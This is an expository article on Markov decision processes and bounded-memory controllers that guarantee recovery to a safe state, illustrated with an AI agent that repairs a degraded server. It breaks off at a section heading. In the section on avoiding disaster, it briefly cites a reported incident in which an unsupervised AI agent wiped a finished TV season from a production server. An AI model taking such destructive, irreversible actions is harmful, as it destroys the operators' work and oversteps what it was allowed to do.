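# Bounded-memory controllers and guaranteed recovery to a safe state, in Markov decision processes and in AI agents

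## What a guarantee of recovery says

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a controller acting on a system that responds partly by chance. In each state the controller picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability distribution of the next state. Computer scientists use MDPs to design control systems and to verify programs that make random choices. One question they ask is whether some controller can always bring the system back from a bad state to a safe one. In practice, the controller must have bounded memory, because a controller on a real machine has only finitely many internal configurations. Much of the theory comes from the study of games on graphs, where an MDP is a game with a single player. In their textbook *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023) trace these models from automata and logic to program verification.

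An AI agent might look after a web server that sometimes enters a degraded configuration, in which it still answers requests, but slowly or with errors. The agent can restart the server, fail over to a spare machine, throttle the load or toggle a setting. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists these mitigations for agents in network and IT operations, and identifies the typical failure as a wrong change at the wrong time. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, treats such an agent as a control system, because operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy.

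A supplier's promise that an agent will return the server to a safe state has no settled meaning in the literature on language-model agents. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis of a tool called Wink in which a language model reads the agent's history, the tool's intervention and the next 15 steps. The agent counts as recovered if the misbehaviour does not recur within those steps and the work clearly moves forward. In *EvoUndo* (2026), which covers agents that modify their own supporting software, recovery means restoring a state observationally equivalent to the one before the change. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) limits the term to preset classes of failure, repair actions, checks and budgets. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found no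 agreed definition of a "recovered" agent. Recovery in one of these senses need not mean recovery in another. An agent that passes the 15-step test may relapse at step 16, and a faithfully restored configuration may be the one that caused the trouble.

### The model and the controller

An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The safe region T is the set of states the system must return to.

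A toy version of the server has three states: healthy, degraded and lost. While the server is healthy, the agent only monitors it, and at each step the server becomes degraded with probability 0.01. When the server is degraded, the agent can restart or rebuild it. A restart makes the server healthy with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. A rebuild makes it healthy with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 destroys the data and leaves the server lost. No action leads out of the lost state. The safe region contains only the healthy state.

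A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from what the controller has observed so far. It may use the whole history, which grows without limit. A bounded-memory controller must summarise that history as one of a fixed, finite set M of memory states. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, define such a controller by M, an initial memory state and two functions. The action-choice function σₐ takes the current memory state and observation and returns a probability distribution over actions. The memory-update function σᵤ takes the memory state, the observation and the chosen action and returns the next memory state. In the toy server the observation is the state itself, but in many systems several states look the same to the controller. The size of a controller is its number of memory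 states, so ten bits of memory give a size of 1,024, and a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation, has size 1. A language-model agent with a limited context window seems to be a very large controller of this kind, if this definition fits it at all.

A restart-only controller restarts the server whenever it is degraded, and it needs no memory. An escalating controller restarts the server twice and then, if the server is still degraded, rebuilds it. This controller needs three memory states, 0, 1 and 2. Its update function adds one after each restart and resets the state to 0 when the controller observes a healthy server.

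Once the policy is fixed, nobody has a choice left to make, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves at random with probabilities that depend only on where it is. For a controller with memory, the states of the chain are pairs (s, m) of a system state and a memory state. The probability of a step from (s, m) to (s′, m′) is

Σₐ σₐ(m, s)(a) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions a for which σᵤ(m, s, a) = m′. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give the same construction for a slightly different controller, whose memory update may be random and uses the new observation.

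The escalating controller's chain has nine pairs. Starting from (degraded, 0), each restart works with probability 1/2, so both restarts fail and the rebuild happens with probability 1/4. The rebuild succeeds with probability 0.9, so the server becomes healthy with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.975. The data is lost with probability 0.025.

### How strong the guarantee is

The supplier's "will" can stand for four different strengths of promise.

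- **Sure recovery:** some policy reaches the safe region on every run that the model allows, however the chance events fall.
- **Almost-sure recovery:** one policy reaches it with probability exactly 1.
- **Limit-sure recovery:** for every error tolerance ε above zero, some policy reaches it with probability at least 1 − ε. The policy may change with ε.
- **Positive-probability recovery:** some policy reaches it with probability above 0.

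The restart-only controller shows the difference between sure and almost-sure recovery. Each restart independently has a 1/2 chance of fixing the server, so the chance that the server is still degraded after k restarts is 1/2ᵏ. This is below one in a thousand for k = 10 and tends to zero as k grows, so the controller recovers the server with probability 1. But the model also allows a run in which every restart fails and the server stays degraded forever. Because this run is possible, even though it has probability zero, recovery is almost sure rather than sure.

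A guarantee of recovery with probability 1 also doesn't specify how long recovery will take. If the fair coin is replaced by one that comes up heads once in a million tosses, and each restart takes a minute, recovery still has probability 1, but the expected wait is a million minutes, or nearly two years. There is a 37% chance that a million restarts will not be enough. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) relates the strength of a guarantee to recovery time in a more general setting, where an opponent moves at the same time as the controller. If recovery is sure, the number of states bounds the time it takes. If it is almost sure but not sure, only the expected time has a bound. If it is limit-sure but not almost sure, the expected time has no bound either.

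Limit-sure and almost-sure recovery coincide in an MDP whose state the controller can see, but they can differ when the controller lacks information. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a deck of cards. One card is missing from a standard deck of 52. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, but can guess the missing card only once. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared and then names the remaining one wins with probability 1.

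Suppose instead that someone has added a duplicate of one card, and the player must name it. The player can count how often each card appears and name the most frequent. Counting for longer makes an error less likely, but the player has to stop at some point to win, and the wrong card may have the highest count then. So for every tolerance above zero there is a policy that meets it, but no policy reduces the chance of failure to zero. An agent that must diagnose a fault from noisy symptoms before making one irreversible repair faces much the same problem. Longer counts also take more memory, which is limited in a bounded-memory controller. Asadi and colleagues therefore fix the number of memory states first and ask whether every tolerance above zero can be met by some policy of that size.

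A guarantee of recovery with positive probability is very weak, because it means only that recovery is possible. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) point out in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that a policy that picks actions uniformly at random meets this guarantee whenever the model contains any path to the target.

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol give two reasons for asking whether recovery has probability 1 rather than whether its probability meets a threshold such as 0.999. The right threshold is hard to choose when the model is itself a simplification, and errors in the transition probabilities don't change the answer to the probability-1 question. If a restart works with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the restart-only controller still recovers the server almost surely. The answer could change only if the modeller left out a transition or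 included one that the real server lacks.

### What counts as recovering

The word "recovery" can also refer to four different goals. The first is to reach the safe region at least once. The second, called a Büchi objective, is to visit the region infinitely often, so that the system returns after every relapse. The third, a coBüchi objective, is to stay there permanently from some point on. The fourth is to reach the region without passing through a disaster first. The table gives the probability that each example controller achieves each goal when the server starts out degraded.

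| Goal | What the run must do | Restart-only | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | be healthy at least once | 1 | 0.975 |
| Return again and again (Büchi) | be healthy infinitely often | 1 | 0 |
| Reach and stay (coBüchi) | be healthy at every step from some point on | 0 | 0 |
| Reach while avoiding disaster | be healthy before it is ever lost | 1 | 0.975 |

Each time the server degrades, the escalating controller has a 2.5% risk of losing the data. That risk is small for a single episode, but a healthy server always degrades again, so the data is lost in the fortieth episode on average, and with probability 1 over an endless run. The restart-only controller reaches the healthy state with probability 1 from every state it can get into. This guarantee still holds after each relapse, so the server returns to the healthy state infinitely often.

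A server can return to a healthy state infinitely often and still be healthy very rarely. The restart-only controller keeps the server healthy about 98% of the time with the fair coin but about 0.01% of the time with the one-in-a-million coin. The Büchi objective holds with probability 1 in both cases.

No controller can keep this server healthy, because it degrades by itself. The coBüchi goal makes sense only if the safe region contains some set of states that the controller can keep the system inside. Sometimes enlarging the safe region solves the problem. If the operator can tolerate a degraded server and fears only data loss, the healthy and degraded states together form a safe region that the restart-only controller never leaves.

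Requiring the controller to avoid disaster adds nothing to almost-sure reachability in the toy model, because the lost state is a dead end, and a controller that risks entering it before recovery cannot reach the healthy state with probability 1. The requirement matters when the system can pass through a disaster and appear healthy afterwards. A server with an empty disk may pass all its health checks, and a model that classifies it as healthy will count the wipe as a successful recovery. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. The modeller has to give such losses their own states, and the specification has to forbid those states before recovery and, if the data still matter, afterwards too.

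Any of the four goals can be combined with any of the four strengths, and a guarantee of recovery is complete only if it specifies one of each. When no goal is specified, "almost-sure recovery" means reaching the safe region at least once with probability 1.

### What it means to certify a controller

"Certify" is ambiguous as well, between three tasks that start from different information.

The broadest task is to decide whether a controller that guarantees recovery exists, given the MDP, the safe region and sometimes a limit on the number of memory states. A useful procedure also produces the controller when there is one. If a memoryless policy, which has one memory state, guarantees recovery, then so does some policy with any larger number of states. If no memoryless policy does, a policy with two memory states still may.

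A narrower task is to check a particular controller against a known model. Here the Markov chain does most of the work. With finitely many states, the chain ends up with probability 1 in a recurrent class, a set of states that can all reach one another and that no transition leaves, and it then visits every state in the class infinitely often. So a checker can settle the matter by searching a graph:

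- For almost-sure reachability, every pair (s, m) that the chain can get to before it recovers must have a path to the safe region.
- For the Büchi objective with probability 1, every recurrent class within reach must contain a safe state.
- For the coBüchi objective with probability 1, every such class must consist entirely of safe states.

The escalating controller fails all three tests, because the chain can reach the lost state and has no path out of it.

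The remaining task is to check a particular controller against a system known only through samples, which is the usual position of someone who has bought an agent and can watch it run. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) argues that simulation alone cannot do this, because runs may be arbitrarily long and success on the sampled runs does not rule out one that fails for ever. On the toy server, twenty rebuilds in a row succeed about 12% of the time, so a clean record of that length does not show that rebuilding is harmless. Nor does a long record of failure prove that recovery is impossible. If a restart works once in a million attempts, 10,000 failures in a row are to be expected, and they look exactly like the behaviour of a server on which restarts never work. The paper proves that, because of such rare transitions, no method can work if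 its number of samples depends only on the size of the system and the desired confidence. Knowing a lower bound, p_min, on every non-zero transition probability removes this obstacle.

Whether a controller with a fixed number of memory states can give each of these guarantees depends on what we assume about the system and about what the controller can observe. The most favourable assumptions are that the controller sees the full state and that there is one known environment, with finitely many states and known transition probabilities.

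## When the agent sees the full state

Under these assumptions, if any policy reaches the safe region with probability 1, even one that uses the full history, then so does a deterministic memoryless policy, which is a table with one action for each state. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), a work on verification algorithms, gives the stronger result that a single table works from every state where recovery with probability 1 is possible. An agent that recovers and then relapses into a different bad state can therefore keep using the same table.

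Suppose a degraded server allows two repairs. A retry makes it healthy with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. A forced repair makes it healthy with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys it permanently. An agent that always retries recovers the server with probability 1, in 10 steps on average, while one that always forces the repair recovers it with probability 0.9. It is easy to see that the table for this server should choose the retry, but finding the right table for a model with thousands of states requires an algorithm.

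### Finding the recoverable states

The algorithm begins by treating every state as recoverable, and then deletes the states that turn out not to be. Only the first visit to the safe region matters, so a run can end there. The candidate set at first contains all the states, and each pass has two steps:

1. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leading out of the candidate set. If a state outside the safe region has no actions left, delete that state as well, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
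2. Keep the states from which some path of remaining actions leads to the safe region, and delete the others.

The algorithm stops when a pass deletes nothing. The candidate set then contains exactly the states from which almost-sure recovery is possible.

On the example server, the first pass deletes the destroyed state because no path leads out of it. The second pass deletes the forced repair because it can lead to the destroyed state. The degraded state remains because a retry can still lead from it to the healthy state, and a third pass changes nothing.

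The passes have to repeat because one deletion can make another necessary. Suppose the agent can only wait or force the repair. The first pass again deletes the destroyed state, and the second deletes the forced repair. The agent can still avoid destruction by waiting, but waiting never leads to the healthy state, so the degraded state is deleted too. Before the forced repair was deleted, the degraded state had a path to safety through the repair and a way to avoid destruction by waiting, but no single action offered both.

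If we instead built the set outwards from the safe region, adding a state whenever some action is certain to lead into the set, we would find only the states that allow sure recovery. We would miss the degraded state, because a retry may leave the server as it was.

The algorithm never deletes a recoverable state. Let X be the set of states from which some policy recovers almost surely. Such a policy cannot take an action that might leave X before it reaches the safe region, because every policy fails with positive probability from outside X. So each state in X has an action that stays in X and a path to the safe region within X. Neither step of the algorithm can delete such a state while the rest of X remains.

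Chatterjee and Łącki (2013), in *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth*, describe the same set without reference to any procedure. They separate the points where the controller chooses the next step from the points where the next step is random. They then consider sets in which every member has a path to the target inside the set and no random step leads out. The union of two such sets is another such set, so there is a single largest one, and they prove that it is the set in question.

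### What the algorithm costs and what it ignores

In a model with n states, at most n − 1 passes can delete a state, because the safe states always survive. After those, one pass may delete only actions, and the final pass deletes nothing, so the algorithm needs at most n + 1 passes. Each pass is a graph search that takes time proportional to the number of transitions, m, so the total time is at most of order n·m, which is polynomial. More elaborate methods are faster. In 2013 Chatterjee and Łącki gave the best general bound as m times the smaller of √m and n^(2/3), and *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) reduced the expected time to nearly linear.

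Chatterjee and Łącki's algorithms exploit a graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. One of them runs in linear time for any fixed treewidth. Programs tend to have graphs with low treewidth. For example, the control-flow graph of a C program without "goto" statements has treewidth at most 6. The paper also shows how to update the answer with little computation when the controller loses an action, as happens when an operator revokes one of an agent's permissions.

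Parallel hardware is likely to be of limited help in deciding almost-sure recovery, because the problem is at least as hard as evaluating a logic circuit, which computer scientists believe cannot be parallelised efficiently in general. Any logic circuit can be turned into an MDP by making each OR gate a state where the controller picks one of the gate's inputs, and each AND gate a state where a fair coin flip determines the input. The circuit's output is true exactly when the controller can reach a true circuit input with probability 1.

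A bigger practical problem is that the running time is polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. A server with 100 on/off settings has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. Symbolic algorithms, such as those in *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms*, reduce the problem by operating on sets of states at once, but they do not remove it.

The algorithm uses only the support of the model, which is the set of transitions with positive probability. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore don't affect its answer, but it also ignores how large each risk is. Suppose that a retry works once in a million attempts, and that a forced repair destroys the server once in a billion. Almost any operator would force the repair, but the algorithm deletes that action because its risk is not zero. Taking the size of the risks into account requires computing probabilities as well. According to Chatterjee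 and Łącki, the best algorithms for doing so run the probability-1 analysis first and then compute the probabilities.

### Why the policy works

The deletions leave a set W of states, each with some remaining actions. The distance of a state in W is the smallest number of steps in which the remaining actions can lead from it to the safe region. For each state, the table lists a remaining action that has a positive probability of reducing the distance by one. Other remaining actions may keep recovery possible without making progress, so an agent that always chose them, for example by waiting forever in a recoverable state, would never recover.

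To prove that this table almost surely recovers the system, we divide time into blocks of n steps, where n is the number of states. Let p be the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model. No distance exceeds n, and each step reduces the distance with probability at least p. So from any state in W at the start of a block, the system reaches the safe region during that block with probability at least pⁿ.

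If a block fails, the system is still in W, because the table contains no action that could lead out. The next block then has at least the same chance of success. The probability that k blocks in a row all fail is at most

(1 − pⁿ)ᵏ,

which tends to zero as k grows, however small pⁿ is. The system therefore recovers with probability 1. For the example server a block of one step is enough, and the bound becomes 0.9ᵏ.

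The same inequality gives an explicit upper bound on recovery time, usually a very loose one. Another way to prove almost-sure recovery is to find a ranking supermartingale, a score that falls by a fixed amount on average at every step. On the example server, the expected number of remaining steps is such a score. It is 10 in the degraded state, and one retry lowers it to 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

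The argument requires each attempt's chance of success to stay above some fixed positive level. If successive attempts succeeded with probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all runs would never recover, even though every attempt had some chance. This cannot happen in a finite MDP with a memoryless policy, because the chance of success from a given state is always the same.

The agent doesn't have to make the best choice every time. A policy that picks at random among the remaining actions also recovers almost surely, because in every block it has some fixed chance of following a shortest path, though it may take much longer.

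### Why there is no gap below probability 1

An agent on the example server could mix its repairs, forcing with probability q at each step and retrying otherwise. It then recovers the server with probability

(0.1 + 0.8q) / (0.1 + 0.9q).

This probability equals 0.9 when q = 1 and about 0.991 when q = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as q shrinks. So for any error tolerance above zero, some mixed policy meets it, which is what limit-sure recovery requires. The limit, q = 0, is also a policy, and it recovers with probability exactly 1.

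The same thing happens in every finite MDP whose state the controller can see. Chatterjee and colleagues, in the paper with the card games, recall that some deterministic memoryless policy always achieves the highest possible probability of recovery. With n states and a actions, there are at most aⁿ such policies. If policies can recover with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the best of these must recover with probability exactly 1, because no policy does better. The argument fails for the player who has to name a duplicated card only because the deck's composition is hidden.

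### Returning, staying and avoiding disaster

Memoryless policies are also enough for the more demanding goals. In their work on partial observation, Chatterjee and colleagues note that with full observation these policies suffice for every parity objective. A parity objective assigns a number to each state and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. For repeated return (Büchi), safe states have the number 0 and all others have 1. For reaching and staying (coBüchi), safe states have the number 2 and all others have 1.

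The reason lies in what a run does in the long term. An end component is a set of states in which the controller can remain forever and can get from any state to any other. Whatever the policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. This reduces both goals to the problem already solved:

- For repeated return, find the end components that contain a safe state, and reach one of them almost surely. Once inside, keep heading for the safe state.
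- For reaching and staying, find the end components that consist entirely of safe states, and reach one of them almost surely. Once inside, take only actions that stay there.

Each instruction depends only on the current state, so a table can still hold the whole policy. According to the paper with the card games, the best achievable probability for a parity objective is the same from every state in an end component, and it is either 0 or 1. The value again depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

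If the agent must reach the safe region without passing through a disaster, the modeller turns every disaster state into a dead end and runs the original algorithm, which then deletes those states and every action that could enter them.

### Deadlines

All of these guarantees allow unlimited time. Suppose instead that the example server must be healthy within 10 steps, after which its customers leave. We can find the best policy by working backwards. With one step left, forcing succeeds with probability 0.9 and retrying with probability 0.1, so the agent should force. With two steps left, forcing still gives 0.9, but retrying and then forcing if necessary gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, so the agent should retry. By the same comparison, it should retry at every earlier step.

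The agent should therefore retry nine times and then force the repair. It fails only if all nine retries and the forced repair fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.961. The table compares this policy with the two fixed actions for several deadlines.

| Deadline in steps | Always retry | Always force | Retry until the last step, then force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
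| 5 | 0.410 | 0.900 | 0.934 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.900 | 0.961 |
| 22 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.900 | 0.999 |

No memoryless policy can match the last column once there is more than one step, because the server looks the same at every step while the right action changes. Randomness helps a little. With a 10-step deadline, an agent that forces with probability about 0.36 at each step succeeds with probability 0.911, but to do better it has to count steps. The escalating controller, which restarts the first toy server twice and then rebuilds it, is optimal for a three-step deadline, although it was a mistake when time was unlimited.

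The agent needs memory here only because the goal depends on the time remaining, which the state doesn't include. If the server displayed that time, a table with one action for each combination of state and time would be enough.

The longer the deadline, the less counting is worth. At 50 steps, the agent that always retries is within half a percentage point of the best policy. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012), in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games*, use this effect to limit the memory that any deadline requires. In their model every chance event is a fair coin toss. If the deadline is longer than 2 · log(1/ε) · 2ⁿ steps, with logarithms to base 2, a policy that ignores it comes within ε of the best success probability. If it is shorter, the controller can simply count the steps. Either way it needs at most

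log log(1/ε) + n + 1

bits of memory. This sounds small, but it is a number of bits. With 20 states and ε = 0.001 it comes to just over 24 bits, or about 21 million memory states.

Some systems need this much memory, up to a constant factor in the number of bits. In one of the paper's examples, the controller waits a random time and then chooses between two routes to the target. The slow route takes three moves and always works, while the quick one takes two and works half the time. The quick route is the right choice only when exactly two moves remain. To stay within ε of the best result, the controller has to distinguish about log(1/ε) arrival times.

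Another family of examples shows why the bound also includes n. One route to the target opens only after i coin tosses in a row have come up tails, which takes time that grows exponentially with i. The controller should give up on that route when the deadline is exponentially many steps away, so a controller that counts steps has to count that far. Exact optimality can be even more demanding, because the best action may keep changing however far away the deadline is. The paper constructs systems in which every optimal policy is periodic, with a period that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

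### Budgets

A deadline is a budget that can only shrink, but other budgets, such as prepaid computing credit, can also grow. Suppose the server gains one credit with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3 on each step in service. The agent can also take the server out of service for a step, which always adds one credit. The credit starts at zero and must never become negative, and from some point on the server must stay in service permanently. The agent sees every gain and loss but has to keep track of the total itself.

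An agent with unlimited memory can meet both requirements with probability 1 by leaving service only when the credit is zero. The credit tends to rise, so the agent leaves only twice on average, and with probability 1 only finitely often. A bounded-memory controller cannot meet both requirements with probability 1. If it keeps leaving service forever, it breaks the second requirement. If it stops for good, a long enough run of losses will exhaust whatever credit it has saved, and such a run always has positive probability.

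A bounded-memory controller can still come very close. One that saves 20 credits and then stays in service for good fails about once in two million runs, and saving more reduces the risk as far as desired. Bounded-memory controllers can therefore achieve limit-sure success here but not almost-sure success, even though the agent sees the full state.

*Finite-Memory Strategies for Almost-Sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs* (Dantam and Mayr, 2024) describes which goals can require infinite memory when combined with an energy objective, a budget that must never fall below zero. Finite memory is enough to succeed with probability 1 when the other goal is repeated return, but infinite memory can be needed when it is reaching and staying, and therefore for parity objectives in general. Even then, finite memory is enough to come within ε of the best probability, although the known bound is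 doubly exponential.

The main theorem combines the energy condition with a requirement that the mean payoff, the long-run average of a second reward, be strictly positive. Finite memory is enough to satisfy both with probability 1. The policy alternates between two phases. In the gain phase it aims for a positive average, and when energy runs low it switches to a bailout phase that only restores energy. The controller records energy only up to a cap and forgets any excess, so it sometimes performs an unnecessary bailout. With a high enough cap, this happens rarely enough that the average stays positive.

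In the credit example, these bailouts can be rare. If the agent records at most 10 credits and leaves service whenever its record reaches zero, the server is out of service for one step in 3,070. That is acceptable if the operator wants high average availability, but not if the operator wants the interruptions to stop for good.

Dantam and Mayr prove that exponentially large memory is sometimes necessary, even with five states, two kinds of reward and no reward larger than 1, and even for controllers that randomise. The theorem also requires the average to be strictly above zero. If it only has to be at least zero, finite memory no longer suffices in general.

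### Combining a worst-case guarantee with a probable one

An operator may want a modest guarantee on every possible run and a better one with probability 1. In a variant of the first toy server, a restart still works half the time, but a call to an engineer, who always succeeds, replaces the rebuild. The operator requires the server to return to health after every relapse on every possible run, and wants the calls to stop eventually with probability 1.

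Restarts alone don't meet the worst-case requirement, because they could all fail, so the agent needs a limit on the number of restarts before it calls. If the limit is fixed at ten, for example, about one relapse in a thousand leads to a call, and over an endless run the calls never stop. The agent can instead allow one restart in the first relapse, two in the second and so on. It then calls in the k-th relapse with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the expected number of calls over the whole endless run is one. But it has to count relapses without limit, which no bounded-memory controller can do. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) states the general result that combining a sure Büchi objective with an almost-sure coBüchi objective needs infinite memory, even in MDPs.

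Finite memory is enough for a controller that must meet a low payoff threshold surely and a higher one almost surely, if both requirements concern performance over short stretches of time. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) studies objectives of this kind, in which, from some point on, the average payoff measured from any step must reach the threshold within a window of ℓ steps.

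For either requirement alone, ℓ memory states suffice. Meeting both can require a number proportional to the larger of ℓ and the number of states |V|, and order |V| · ℓ memory states always suffice. In one of Gaba's examples, a memoryless policy suffices for either requirement alone, but meeting both takes three memory states because the controller keeps returning to the same state and must leave it by a different exit on each of three successive visits. In another version of the objective, the window has no preset length but must stay bounded throughout the run. A memoryless policy then suffices for either requirement alone. Meeting both can require a number of memory states proportional to |V| · w, where w is the largest payoff, but never more than order |V|³ · w.

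Limit-sure and almost-sure success differ here too, even with unlimited memory. Suppose a server can run indefinitely in a reduced mode that meets the low threshold, and each attempt to restore full service may fail and briefly push performance below that threshold. To restore full service with probability 1, the agent must keep trying for as long as it fails. But every attempt could fail, and performance would then keep dropping, which violates the sure requirement. If the agent instead tries a large fixed number of times and then settles for the reduced mode, it meets the low threshold on every run and the high one with probability as close to 1 as desired. The memory it needs to count the attempts can grow exponentially with the number of states.

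## When part of the state is hidden

An agent that looks after a server rarely sees the server's full state. It sees response times, error rates and logs, and different faults can produce the same readings. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this situation. The controller still knows the list of states and the transition probabilities, but at each step it receives only an observation, which several states may share.

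Suppose that a server is slow because of either a memory leak or a disk fault, and that the readings are the same in both cases. The agent has three actions:

- A restart cures a leak with probability 1/2 and does nothing for a disk fault.
- A scan raises an alarm with probability 1/2 if the disk is faulty, and never raises a false alarm.
- A rebuild from backup cures a disk fault, but if the disk was sound it overwrites good data, which are then lost for good.

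### Keeping track of what is possible

The belief support is the set of states the system could be in, given everything observed so far. The controller updates it in two steps. After an action a, it collects every state that a can lead to from some member of the current set B. It then strikes out the states that don't match the new observation o. In the notation of Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, with minor changes, the new set is

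B′ = ( ⋃ Supp P(· | s, a) ) ∩ {states with observation o},

where the union runs over the states s in B, and Supp P(· | s, a) is the set of states that a can lead to from s.

When the server is slow, the agent starts with the belief support {leak, disk fault}. A restart can lead to a leak, a disk fault or a healthy server, so if the server is still slow afterwards, the set is again {leak, disk fault}. A scan without an alarm also leaves the set unchanged, but an alarm rules out the leak, so the agent can then rebuild the disk without risk.

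The belief support doesn't record how likely each state is. If the two faults are equally likely at first, ten failed restarts reduce the probability of a leak to 1 in 1,025, but the leak stays in the support. A rebuild at that point would lose the data about once in a thousand cases. Almost-sure recovery rules out that risk just as it rules out a risk of one half.

For the same reason, almost-sure recovery depends only on the belief support. The overall probability of recovery is a weighted average over the states the system could be in. Whatever the positive weights are, this average equals 1 only if the policy recovers with probability 1 from each of those states.

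This leads to a simple controller. A set of states is recoverable if some policy recovers almost surely when that set is the belief support. An action is permitted at a recoverable set if it can lead only to recoverable sets. The controller picks at random among the permitted actions. A policy that recovers almost surely takes only permitted actions, so from each state in the set, some path of permitted actions leads to the safe region, and the random picks follow that path with positive probability. Because there are finitely many pairs of a state and a set, the chance of recovering within some fixed number of steps has a positive lower bound. The block argument from the fully observed case then shows that the controller recovers with probability 1.

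On the slow server, this controller chooses at random between restarting and scanning until the server recovers or the alarm sounds, and it rebuilds the disk only after an alarm. In general, it only has to remember the belief support. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so exponentially many memory states are always enough for almost-sure recovery.

An algorithm that computes the recoverable sets has to check every member of a set separately. Suppose the agent can only restart. From {leak, disk fault}, a restart leads either to {healthy} or back to the same set. If the algorithm treats the set as a single state of an ordinary MDP, recovery looks almost sure, because each restart seems to have a new chance of working. But if the disk is at fault, no restart will ever work. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues give a similar counterexample in *Revelations* (2024). Junges,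 Jansen and Seshia state in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) that recovery is almost sure in the MDP of sets exactly when it is almost sure in the original POMDP, which the restart-only server disproves. A correct algorithm works on pairs of a state and a set, and deletes a set if any of its members has no path to the safe region. There are n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ such pairs, so this takes exponential time.

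Recoverable sets do not combine. If the agent can restart and rebuild but not scan, it can recover almost surely from a known leak and from a known disk fault, but not from {leak, disk fault}, because nothing ever rules out the leak while the server stays slow. (By restarting for longer before it rebuilds, it can still bring the probability of recovery as close to 1 as desired.)

### A system that forces the controller to count

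The slow server needs no memory because the alarm is showing when it matters. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger construct systems in which exponential memory is unavoidable.

Their system contains several hidden loops whose lengths are different prime numbers. The first step puts the system at the start of a loop chosen uniformly at random. The controller can then wait or commit. Waiting moves the system one state further round its loop. Committing leads to the safe region if the system is in the last state of its loop, and to a dead end otherwise. Every state produces the same observation, so the controller learns nothing from its observations. An agent would face this problem if a repair were possible only during a maintenance window that recurs every 2, 3, 5 or 7 minutes, and the agent didn't know which.

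Loops of length 2, 3, 5 and 7 have 17 states in total. After t waits, the system is in the last state of a loop of length p exactly when p divides t. The controller can't observe which loop the system is in, so it can commit without risk only when 2, 3, 5 and 7 all divide t. The smallest such t is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A controller can recover with certainty by counting from 0 to 210 and then committing, which takes 211 memory states.

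No smaller controller recovers with probability 1, even if it chooses its actions at random. The shortest sequence of waits that can lead from the initial memory state to one where the controller commits with positive probability never passes through the same memory state twice, since otherwise it could be shorter. With 210 memory states or fewer, this sequence therefore has at most 209 waits. After fewer than 210 waits, at least one loop is not in its last state, so the controller commits too early with positive probability, although randomising can make this mistake rarer.

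A memoryless policy does much worse than that. If it commits with probability c at each step, it succeeds in a loop of length p with probability

c(1 − c)ᵖ / (1 − (1 − c)ᵖ),

which rises towards 1/p as c shrinks but never reaches it. Over the four loops, the probability of success stays below the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, or about 0.294. A controller with more memory can cycle through its memory states and commit with a small probability whenever it returns to the start. The table shows what such controllers achieve.

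| Memory states | When the controller may commit | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at any step | below 0.294 |
| 6 | at every 6th step | below 0.586 |
| 30 | at every 30th step | below 0.786 |
| 105 | at every 105th step | below 0.875 |
| 211 | after exactly 210 waits | 1 |

The count grows much faster than the number of loop states. The first ten primes give 129 loop states, and the controller has to count to 6,469,693,230, which fits in 33 bits. With N loop states, the count grows roughly like e^√(N ln N), which is faster than any polynomial but well below the upper bound of 2ᴺ.

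Belly and colleagues close most of that gap with a system of n + 4 states whose controller needs about 2ⁿ memory states. In their example, the belief support behaves like a binary number with n digits, all initially 1. At each step the controller receives a random signal between 1 and n. A signal that matches the position of the lowest 1 reduces the number by one, a smaller signal changes nothing, and a larger one resets every digit to 1. The controller can commit without risk only when the number is zero. For n = 20, the system has 24 states and the controller needs about a million memory states. It will also wait an extremely long time, because the signals have to bring the number down from 1,048,575 to zero without a reset.

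### Memory for the other goals

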